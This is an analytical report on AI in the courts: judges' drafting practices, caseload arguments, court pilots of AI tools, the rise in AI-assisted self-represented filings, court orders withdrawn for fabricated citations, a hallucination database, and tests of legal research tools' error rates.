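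Writing can also test a decision, because judges sometimes change their minds when an argument that seemed sound fails as they write it out. AI can produce a fluent opinion for either side, so a judge who has it write the draft loses that test. Amy Cyphert, the law professor who spoke alongside Braswell, asked whether lawyers who leave drafting to AI lose "a cognitive benefit to writing".

Schlegel's rules in *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) address several of these problems. Under them, the judge reads the briefs and the record, identifies the issues and does preliminary research before anyone uses AI. The tool then writes a neutral memo without conclusions, and the judge tests it with questions such as which facts one side emphasises and the other ignores. The tool drafts a ruling only after the court has taken a position, and the sample prompt has a blank for the judge's reasons. People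 then check every factual statement against the record.

A panel described in Thomson Reuters' *The judges guide to AI adoption without compromising authority* also says judges should look at a case before AI does, but it goes further and tells them to write all findings of fact and legal conclusions themselves. Rodriguez, who starts with an AI timeline and sometimes ends with an AI draft, would not meet either requirement.

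The stricter approach takes more time. A judge who has read the whole record needs a timeline less, and the large time savings Rodriguez hopes for come mainly from not having to read everything first. To save time, a clerk could read the key exhibits without AI while the judge works from the tool's timeline, and the two could compare notes before the judge decides. The judge can also write down the result and the main reasons before opening any draft, which makes it easier to see what the tool added.

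A judge who decides from a law clerk's memo also depends on what the clerk chose to include, and Rodriguez points out that a careless judge could always copy the winning side's brief. But a judge can ask a clerk what the memo left out, and a clerk who has read the exhibits may remember the email. If the clerk worked from the same AI timeline, neither of them will know the email exists.

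## Caseload as a reason for courts to adopt AI

Judges and court officials who favour AI often argue that courts have too many filings and too few people to read them. Four speakers discussed this on 16 April 2026 at FutureLaw, a conference held at Stanford Law School by CodeX, the university's centre for legal technology. The school advertised the session by claiming that AI, used correctly, could "help clear judicial backlogs".

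### The panel at Stanford

Two of the speakers came from California's state courts. Yvonne Campos is a judge of the San Diego County Superior Court, and Erica Yew retired from the Santa Clara bench in January 2026. The others were Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded and runs Learned Hand. The company sells an AI tool to courts, so Klapper profits if they accept the argument.

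Campos called state trial courts "the ERs of the legal profession" and said she has between one and 130 cases a day, according to *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (Daily Journal, 2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that panelists said three quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. Klapper added that eight in ten state court hearings are delayed.

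Most of these examples are weak evidence about federal judges, who have fewer cases and more help. Schwartz (2026), a California state judge, reports in *Beyond chatbots* having about 930 civil cases in July 2026 and a third of one research attorney's time. Schwartz estimates that a federal district judge might have roughly 350 cases and several law clerks. Surden did mention federal judges, citing what appears to be the Northwestern survey's headline figure.

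Campos had also polled her own colleagues. She estimated that 10% to 12% of the court's 135 judges and one commissioner responded, or about 14 to 16 people. The poll covered only one court, and its response rate, about half that of the Northwestern survey, is too low to show how many San Diego judges use AI. Saxena reports that most were unwilling to discuss the subject and that several had tried AI tools but stopped using them because the answers were inaccurate.

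The replies show that time pressure can affect which tool a judge chooses. Some of Campos's colleagues used CoCounsel or Copilot to write orders and summarise testimony. Others told her they still used Gemini or ChatGPT for quick legal research because they could not wait ten minutes for CoCounsel to answer. A judge with 130 cases in a day may therefore pick the faster tool even if it is more likely to invent a case, and that judge also has less time to check the result.

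Adoption also varies from court to court. *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters investigation republished by LAist, found that roughly a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered its records requests used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Yew told the Stanford audience that courts had issued guidance faster than they had built the infrastructure to support it.

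### What grew by 346%

According to Saxena, Klapper said that federal court filings had grown 346% since 2004 with no corresponding increase in judges. The percentage is real, but it describes old cases that are still open, not filings. U.S. Courts' *The Need for Additional Judgeships* (2024) reports that civil cases pending for more than three years rose from 18,280 on 31 March 2004 to 81,617 on 31 March 2024:

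(81,617 − 18,280) ÷ 18,280 ≈ 3.46, or 346%

Filings have grown much more slowly than Klapper is reported to have said. In its annual report for 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts puts the increase at 37% since 1990. Either Klapper misspoke or the article misreported him.

The backlog of old civil cases has also shrunk a little since its recent high, from 89,136 in March 2025 to 85,476 in March 2026, according to consecutive editions of U.S. Courts' *Report on Civil Cases Pending More Than Three Years*. Nothing in these reports links the fall to AI.

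Klapper's point about judges is closer to the truth. The Administrative Office says Congress has added no judgeships since 1990, although its director, in the same message, mentions a "two-decade drought", which would allow for some after 1990. An older Law360 article, *As Judicial Ranks Stagnate, 'Desperation' Hits The Bench*, put the growth since 1990 at 4%. In 2024 Congress passed a bill to create 66 more judgeships, but the president vetoed it. The courts have since sent Congress a new request.

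Even if courts have too few judges, faster reading might not clear the backlog. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Pending, by Length of Time Pending*, which uses a different count, shows that cases at least three years old rose from 53,600 in 2020 to 122,733 in 2025, while the total number of pending cases fell. Some of these older cases are probably mass litigation, in which thousands of similar suits wait for a few test cases. A single mass-filing event gave one federal district in Florida 196,000 self-represented filings in fiscal 2020, over 1,400 times its usual number. An AI summary of each complaint would do little to speed up such cases.

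AI could help more with the volume of evidence. Kathleen Williams, a federal judge in Florida, told U.S. Courts that electronic discovery, the exchange of emails and other digital records before trial, leaves a "vast, vast amount of information" to review. Rodriguez's searches of trial records address this problem.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting Learned Hand, an AI tool, in February 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026), it produces case summaries, research, analysis and drafts, with links to the source material in the case file. It runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summarising motions and help with tentative rulings,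 the provisional decisions judges issue before a hearing.

A court spokesperson gave CalMatters a somewhat different account, saying the testing uses motions that judges have already decided. If that is right, the pilot had not yet saved the court any time. The contract, worth roughly $314,000, also allows tests on live cases. The spokesperson said the court was "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into regular use.

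Riverside County has a smaller agreement worth $10,000. Seven court attorneys who work on civil and probate cases have access and mostly use the tool to draft research memos. The court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, said the court does not use the tool for tentative rulings and that the main question is whether it helps staff at all.

Neither court seems to have published a measurement of time saved. The Los Angeles court reviews the tool every quarter but would not detail its criteria for expansion. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published results when CalMatters reported on the pilot in May. A useful trial would randomly assign similar motions to attorneys with and without the tool, then count the hours spent on each, including checking and corrections.

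Caseload pressure can also lead courts to use AI in the cases where mistakes do the most harm. Klapper asked Riverside officials to list the work that caused "the most pain". For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the largest paper records, including petitions from death row prisoners. The Los Angeles contract also allows tests on motions to suppress evidence and requests to overturn convictions. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that an AI error in such a case could wrongly send someone to prison or let someone off. He thought AI was better suited to routine, repetitive tasks. Slayton says the tool will stay in the civil division until the court's leadership is comfortable with it.

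### Handwriting and formal defects in the appeals courts

Federal appeals courts use AI for tasks much closer to what Hochman had in mind. Sidney Thomas, a Ninth Circuit judge who leads the federal judiciary's AI task force, described them in September 2026. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, says that litigants without lawyers filed 49% of the Ninth Circuit's appeals the previous year, often with handwritten papers. The court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text.

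Thomas said this saves staff time and helps the court understand what these litigants are asking for, but he didn't say how much time it saves. However, a language model may replace a word it can't read with a plausible one, so "I was not told of the hearing" could become "I was told of the hearing". A clerk would have to check the original page, which remains in the file, to find the error.

The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against their procedural and technical rules. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, explained that clerks can then ask a party to correct and refile a defective document. The tool does not reject the appeal, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary refiling. That is a burden for a person without a lawyer, but a much smaller one than losing the case.

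These tools also reach far more cases than a chatbot in one judge's chambers. A clerk's office can run the same check on every brief, even if the judges who read the briefs never use AI.

### AI makes filing cheaper too

AI also makes it easier and cheaper to sue. Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that people never pursue most of their legal claims because it is too hard or expensive. If AI removes some of those barriers, more people can use the courts, but the courts may then struggle to deliver justice to all of them. Schwartz expects more motions as well as more lawsuits. Even Klapper expects AI to increase litigation, though he sees this as a reason to give every judge an "AI clerk".

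Federal filings have changed in a way that fits this argument. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. The share of cases with a self-represented party was roughly 11% for about two decades, then reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before fiscal 2023 to 41,490. If the additional 18,280 cases were shared equally among the 630 active district judges, each would have 29 more per year, although senior and magistrate judges take some of the work.

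Several details point to AI as part of the cause:

- The rise came almost entirely from plaintiffs. Self-represented defendants became slightly less common, which would be odd if the main cause were that people could no longer afford lawyers.
- It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a clear account of the facts is much of the work of filing. It was almost absent from patent and securities cases.
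- In all but six states, filings in fiscal 2025 exceeded the highest annual count from before AI.

None of this proves that AI caused the increase. Chatbots became available everywhere at once, so researchers have no courts without them to compare against. In a separate analysis, *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar rise in the share of cases with self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. The share grew by about 0.73 percentage points more per quarter after the release than before, with no significant jump at the release itself. This pattern is consistent with people gradually learning to use the tools, but other gradual changes could produce it too.

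Both studies also looked for AI text in the complaints. Shah and Levy ran Pangram's detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The "one in five" figure in The Decoder comes from this study. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test the researchers cited did not include legal writing, and that detectors can wrongly flag writing by people who are not native English speakers. The researchers also ran the detector on 800 complaints from before the AI period and it wrongly flagged only one, which weakens the first objection. That check doesn't measure how much AI text the detector misses.

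Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest that AI-written complaints alone can't explain the whole increase. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after, so about 35% of the later cases are additional:

(6,423 − 4,152) ÷ 6,423 ≈ 0.35

But only 13.9% of the later complaints that Cohen-Sasson tested showed strong signs of AI drafting, after allowing for false alarms. The test covered two categories of case and left out complaints on standard court forms, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Some people may also have asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then written the complaint themselves, which a detector could not measure.

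### How much extra work the new cases bring

The effect on the total caseload looks smaller than that on self-represented cases. Cohen-Sasson found that average quarterly filings of all kinds rose only 2.9%, because cases with lawyers fell slightly. Shah and Levy found that the total for fiscal 2025 was 14.4% above the earlier average. The second figure is higher partly because it covers only the latest year, when filings were highest. The studies also count different sets of cases.

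A court's work can grow faster than its number of cases if each case generates more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the items on a court's official list of events in a case, during the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, the total from self-represented cases was 158% above its earlier average. The number of these cases had grown by about 79%, so each one was producing roughly 44% more entries (2.58 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 1.44). This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods and sets of courts. Entries also range from one-line notices to 40-page motions.

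AI-drafted complaints may also take longer to read. Cohen-Sasson found that they contained many more citations than other complaints, and a clerk has to check each citation that matters. Nichole Patton, the Chicago judge who promotes AI education, told Law360 that colleagues were seeing "facts in the case that really don't exist", mostly from self-represented litigants.

Some of the additional filings are a benefit, since they come from people with good claims who could not have sued before. So far there is little sign that these people are winning. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-drafted and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged complaints did not have a higher win rate. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so the gap does not show that AI made their complaints worse. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom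 Success*, Levy said it is still "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win.

### Filings in state courts

The evidence that AI has increased filings is weaker for state courts. *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), begins with a homeowner who has paid $25,000 for a bathroom renovation that never started. A short request to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, produced a usable draft of a lawsuit. Cases like this are often too small to interest a lawyer, so the center looked for a rise in contract disputes.

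The center found that contract cases rose 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023 among 28 states with complete data. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can't explain the larger of the two increases. Contract cases also include debt collection, which a few companies dominate. In Oregon, for example, ten plaintiffs account for more than half of all case filings. The center had no data on which filers used AI or had lawyers. Total civil caseloads were also still below their pre-pandemic level.

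A newer Stanford study found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in state court in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection. KQED reported the finding in November 2026 in *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Many of the people who filed these lawsuits might have sued anyway, so the figure does not show how many lawsuits exist because of AI.

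The National Center for State Courts recommends that courts consider using AI to check whether filings are sufficient and to manage caseloads. An automatic check could be especially useful in debt cases. In Oregon, only 4% of defendants in these cases respond, so an error in a company's complaint may otherwise go unnoticed. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that the center and the American Arbitration Association are also offering courts an AI tool to settle disputes before they reach a judge.

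### How large the savings would have to be

Courts can work out how much time AI would need to save, even without a measurement of how much it does save. If filings are 14.4% above their old level and the staff stays the same, the time spent on an average case must fall by about 13% just to keep up:

1 − (1 ÷ 1.144) ≈ 0.126

Self-represented cases would require a much larger time saving: with 158% more docket entries, courts would have to cut the time spent on each entry by about 61% (1 − 1 ÷ 2.58) to keep the total unchanged. That figure overstates the problem to the extent that the new entries are routine, but a faster timeline in some cases would not come close to offsetting the increase.

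Federal courts do not seem to have fallen further behind on self-represented cases yet. Shah and Levy found that courts resolved about the same share within 180 days in fiscal 2023–2025 as before the pandemic. Judges and staff may have absorbed the extra work by spending less time on each case, working longer or letting other cases wait. AI may also have helped, but only 22% of the judges in the Northwestern survey used it at least weekly, and no court has published how many hours AI has saved.

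## AI errors in court orders

On 23 July 2025, two federal judges in different states withdrew orders that contained invented material. Neither publicly confirmed that AI was involved until October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both. In their replies, the judges described how AI text got through their chambers and into the court record.

### An intern's research in New Jersey

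On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. Grassley (2025) lists them: statements attributed to the defendants that they said they never made, quotations attributed to court decisions that did not contain them, and wrong outcomes for cited cases.

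Lichtman neither mentioned AI nor asked Neals to reconsider the ruling, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, with a note that the court had entered it in error.

In a letter dated 20 October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for researching and drafting opinions, but he had told staff this only verbally. Drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool whose results the clerks verify. This one was an early draft that had not gone through this review and "should have never been docketed".

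Legal research with ChatGPT could explain the misquoted decisions and the wrong outcomes. It less obviously explains the invented quotations attributed to the defendants, since quotations from them should have come from the case file. Neals does not discuss those quotations in his letter.

In late August he issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. He acknowledged in a footnote, which does not mention AI, that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion."

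Neals has since put his ban in writing and tightened the review. A written rule is harder to misunderstand, but this intern had also broken a strict law school policy. Neals acknowledges that ordinary research tools now include AI features that users can't avoid, and that his citation checker uses AI, so his staff still have to judge which features the ban covers.

### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

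On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Jackson, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. His order referred to parties and allegations that were not in the lawsuit, nonexistent declarations by four people, and wording that was not in the state law, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Magnolia Tribune reports that both sides noticed the errors. Two days after the order, the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked Wingate to clarify or correct it.

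In a letter to the Administrative Office, which passed it to Grassley, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, but many of the filings are behind the federal courts' paywall, so it may have been unable to open them and filled the gaps with guesses. Wingate does not say what the clerk typed or uploaded.

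He replaced the order on 23 July. The new version was stamped as filed on 20 July, although he had signed it on 22 July. The state then asked him to put both versions on the docket and address the errors. On 1 August he refused, writing, "No further explanation is warranted" (ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*). He also described the errors as clerical.

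In October, Wingate said that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning. That understates the seriousness of four nonexistent declarations, because a declaration is evidence. Wingate kept the original order off the public docket so that nobody would cite it, but it is still available as an exhibit to one of the motions.

A second law clerk must now review every draft independently before Wingate sees it, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Staff will discover an invented case within minutes when they try to print it, but this step would not have caught the errors in this order, which mostly concerned the parties, the evidence and the text of the law. The second clerk has to compare the draft with the complaint, the exhibits and the statute to find those.

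In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated a later injunction Wingate had issued against the same law and ordered the case reassigned, according to Robinson (2026), *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. The article's headline also mentions fabricated quotations and a nonexistent case. Appeals courts vacate injunctions for many ordinary legal reasons, so the ruling on the injunction alone doesn't show how much the errors mattered. They take cases away from judges much less often.

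### What the judges did not explain

Neals and Wingate wrote their letters a day apart, and several sentences are nearly identical, including the one about a draft that should never have been docketed. They probably had help with the wording from the same source. Both judges said the cause was a skipped review, but their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached that explanation separately.

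Neither judge says who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it himself. These facts matter more than which chatbot the staff used, because even four levels of review in chambers don't help if an early draft can reach the docket without going through them. A simple remedy would be for the person who files an order to require a signed note from whoever checked it.

The lawyers who caught these errors were well placed to do so. CorMedix's lawyers could recognise a quotation their client had never given, and the Mississippi lawyers knew who the parties were. Both cases also had lawyers on each side. If a judge rules against a self-represented prisoner and misstates the outcome of a precedent, there may be nobody with the time or training to notice.

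Both judges corrected their orders without changing the result, so the errors may not have affected how they ruled. However, a judge who has already ruled publicly has some reason to stand by the ruling.

### Fake cases in the parties' papers

An order can contain AI errors even if nobody at the court used AI. Judges often tell one side's lawyer to write up a ruling and then sign the result. In *Campos v. Munoz*, a California appeals court examined an order that had gone wrong in this way. The opinion, from March 2026, appears in State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*

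Joan Pablo Torres Campos, whom the court calls Torres, wanted shared custody of a dog named Kyra after his domestic partnership with Leslie Munoz ended. Munoz's side relied on two cases, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, as authority on emotional stability in custody disputes. *Twigg* does not exist, and the citation given for it leads to a criminal case. There is a real *Teegarden*, but it has a different citation and concerns spousal support.

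The fake cases passed through several hands:

1. A blogger's Reddit article on pet custody called *Twigg* a "watershed" decision. A paralegal friend sent the article to Munoz.
2. Munoz cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court. Her lawyer, a cousin named Roxanne Bonar, cited both cases in a letter to Torres's lawyer. Torres's reply to the court did not point out that *Twigg* was fake.
3. In September 2024 a court commissioner ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to write the order. The lawyer included both of the other side's fake cases, and the commissioner signed it.
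4. When Torres appealed, Bonar cited the cases again. Torres's side now said they were invented. Bonar called this "entirely unfounded" and supplied further citations and a decision date for *Twigg*, all of them also fake.
5. The appeals court ordered Bonar to produce a copy of *Twigg*. She admitted that it did not exist and said she had assumed that citations in the trial court's record "had already been vetted".

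*Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe how a fake case gains legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. The extent of AI's role is unclear. The judges thought AI had apparently generated the fake *Teegarden* case, and Bonar conceded that she might have got false details from AI tools. Nobody established where the blogger found *Twigg*.

Anyone who looked up the citation for *Twigg*, at any stage, would have found a different case, *People v. Mozingo*. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project, including one for developers that flags citations it can't match to a real case. An automatic check might have missed the error in *Twigg* unless it also compared the case names, because the citation does match a real case.

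The appeals court held that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses judicial discretion. But it left the order in place because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and had not objected in time. The court fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the state bar.

According to Saxena, the San Diego judge Yvonne Campos said of the decision at the Stanford conference in April that the appeals court reprimanded the trial judge, and that signing AI-generated work without checking it is now grounds for discipline. In its opinion, the appeals court wrote that the trial court erred, but it punished only Bonar and did not mention disciplining judges. It recommended that the state's Judicial Council or other committees consider guidelines or rules on checking citations.

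Eight days later the appeals judges added a note that California's existing standard, under which judges should verify AI material, appears to apply only when judges or their own staff use AI. On that reading, the standard would not cover the commissioner's order, or a fake case in a proposed order that a lawyer submits to a judge who has banned AI from chambers.

Other appeals courts have dealt with such orders differently. The *Campos* opinion cites *Shahid v. Esaam*, a 2025 decision in which a Georgia court reversed an order because its fake cases prevented meaningful review on appeal.

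In *H.C. v. Contreras*, decided on 28 May 2026, a different California appeals panel considered a mother's request for a protective order for her son against his father. According to *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* (Volokh, 2026), the trial judge relied on a fictitious case even though opposing counsel had "directly and swiftly" pointed out the errors. The law firm Joseph Hollander says the judge had refused to issue the protective order. A timely objection would probably have prevented the error in the dog case, but it did not prevent the error here.

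### The hallucination database

No official body counts these errors nationally. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it does not systematically track even the incidents in which judges act on AI errors in court filings. The usual substitute is a public database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It had 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

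Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opposing party's accusation is normally not enough for inclusion. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 were American:

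| Who relied on the hallucinated material | US entries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-represented litigants | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, including judges, experts and prosecutors | about 20 | 1% |

This puts the number of American judges in the database at roughly 20 or fewer, though the entries for lawyers could include a few more, because one entry can name both a lawyer and a judge. The database also includes judges from other countries. For example, a November 2025 entry from Colombia's Supreme Court lists two false quotations from case law and gives the outcome as "Order quashed" (Charlotin).

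The database probably misses many errors by judges. A case clearly qualifies only if a court discusses the use of AI, and a judge who quietly replaces a faulty order may never mention AI. Neals's footnote, for instance, would not qualify by itself. The database may also list an order like the one in the dog case under the lawyer who supplied the fake citation, even though a judicial officer signed it.

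Entries against lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Among US entries against lawyers that record a payment, the median is $3,000, but some lawyers pay far more. A New York federal judge recently ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, after ending the case as a sanction for them. The judge noted that the lawyer had given the others the "runaround" when they tried to collect (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

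Only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name the tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. It is impossible to tell which kind of tool is more reliable without knowing how many lawyers use each, but the entries confirm that legal tools need checking too. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel. In what appears to be the same case, Saxena reports that the citations were real but the quotations were invented.

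New cases seem to be slowing. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown largely to better AI models and tools. The latest figures will probably rise, however, because Charlotin adds some cases late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but has only 117 from the fourth quarter in total, so at least 33 of the additions seem to date from earlier quarters. Even so, 117 cases in 54 days is a pace of about 200 a quarter, and late additions may not raise that to the spring's level.

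### Why "1,000 incidents" and 808 cases differ

According to Saxena, Harry Surden, the law professor on the Stanford panel, said in April 2026 that there were at least 1,000 recorded incidents of lawyers filing fabricated citations in federal courts. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) gives Charlotin's March count for the United States as 808, which covers both lawyers and self-represented litigants in state and federal courts.

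One month's growth can't explain the gap. In February the Fifth Circuit cited the database for 239 American cases involving lawyers, and even in October there were only 587. Surden's figure would make sense as a worldwide total that includes non-lawyers, since DISCO, a legal software company, reports that the database had 1,174 decisions in April. About 68% of the October entries were American, and 68% of 1,174 is about 800, close to Murph's figure.

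Surden, or whoever reported his remarks, probably applied the worldwide total to American lawyers in federal courts. He may have used another source, but no published count supports the claim as reported.

### Why these counts give no error rate

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides the more than 955 American cases in the database by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, which gives about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. The article acknowledges that this counts only the errors somebody caught. The 40 million also include a huge number of cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate is a poor measure of how often AI-assisted work goes wrong.

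An error rate for judges' AI-assisted orders would require two numbers that nobody has:

error rate = errors caught ÷ (share of errors caught × number of AI-assisted orders)

If the two federal orders of July 2025 are counted as the errors caught, the error rate depends on how many AI-assisted orders judges issued and what share of the faulty ones people caught. If judges had issued 500 and people caught a tenth of the faulty ones, the rate would be 4%. If judges had issued 50,000 and people caught every faulty one, it would be 0.004%, a thousand times lower. These order counts and detection rates are invented, but nothing in the database rules out either pair.

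Changes in the count over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The count could rise because AI makes more mistakes, because more people use it, or because lawyers have learned to look for fake cases. It could fall because the tools improve, or because errors shift towards kinds that are harder to spot, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support.

The incidents are much better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail. An intern ignored a ban, early drafts did not go through review, a losing lawyer copied an opponent's citations, and a judge relied on a fake case after a warning. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to draw a random sample of orders, check every citation, quotation and statement about the record, and learn from chambers which orders involved AI.

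## Reliability concerns and tests of legal research tools

Unlike incidents in court, tests with known answers can show how often AI tools go wrong. These tests are directly relevant to the best-known objection to the Northwestern findings, which came from Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago who has also run experiments on AI judging. He said that judges "just can't gamble" on technology that is "not fully understood" and "known to hallucinate" (*Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*).

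Others worried that errors would damage the courts' standing. Amy Cyphert, the West Virginia law professor, told Axios that AI could add a great deal of value in the federal judiciary but could also undermine public confidence in it, which is already at a historic low. Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana appeals judge, said that judges must be more careful than lawyers because an error in a signed order is "the law". The parties have to obey a mistaken order unless a court changes it, whereas a judge can reject a mistaken argument in a brief.

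Daniel Linna, who co-led the survey, was more hopeful. "Of course there's risks, but there are benefits if we get this right," he said in remarks PYMNTS quoted from Reuters. He told Northwestern Engineering that many judges see a chance to improve access to the courts and the quality of decisions, and that this will take training, best practices and clear policies. In these remarks, he did not dispute Posner's claim that the tools hallucinate.

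The judges who use AI answer Posner by pointing to their own checks. Rodriguez calls the tool "an extra set of eyes", and Christopher Patterson, the Florida chief judge, says human oversight is the one thing courts can't do away with. The strength of that answer depends on how often the tools make mistakes and how many of those mistakes people catch.

### Optimism and concern among the surveyed judges

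Optimists and worriers were almost equally common in the Northwestern survey, at about 43% and 42%. The split varied somewhat by type of judge. These counts come from the percentages that Jaitley and colleagues report, leaving out the six appeals judges:

| Type of judge | Answers | Optimistic | Neutral | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magistrate | 30 | 14 (47%) | 7 (23%) | 9 (30%) |
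| Bankruptcy | 30 | 12 (40%) | 3 (10%) | 15 (50%) |
| District | 42 | 17 (40%) | 5 (12%) | 20 (48%) |

Magistrate judges appear the least concerned about AI, but the 18-point gap between them and district judges has a margin of error of about 22 points. Bankruptcy judges were the most likely to use AI at least weekly, and half of them were concerned about it, so concern does not necessarily keep judges from using the tools.

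One optimistic judge called AI summaries of trial transcripts "a huge time saver". Another thought the judiciary was "woefully behind" in adopting safe tools. One concerned judge foresaw "a sea change of atrophying judicial skills", and another said that "the undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030". A neutral judge repeated a colleague's story about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified.

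Optimistic and concerned judges agree more than the percentages suggest. An optimist expected AI to save judicial resources "so long as accuracy can be confirmed", and a concerned judge wrote that AI has value "so long as the cited sources are verified". They differ more over whether people will do the checking. One concerned judge, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, expected weak researchers and people looking for an easy way out to skip it. The same judge admitted that they would probably not notice invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out.

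### The Stanford study of 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of the AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The researchers registered the study and its questions in advance, which kept them from later choosing questions that made the tools look bad. Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers entered each question by hand and read the answers themselves.

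An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support the claim. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest rate and answered 42% of the questions accurately, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. For comparison, *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% when working without search.

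Some of the errors would have embarrassed a judge who relied on them. Westlaw's tool made up a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave a real case by a different judge. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* repeats another example from the study, in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

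The vendors and the researchers disagreed partly over what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was defensible if it meant only that each link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues replied that a tool linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also pass that test. LexisNexis later said it had promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. A Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented authorities.

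Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only one of the company's tools, Ask Practical Law AI. After those results came out, Thomson Reuters provided access and the researchers added the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI.

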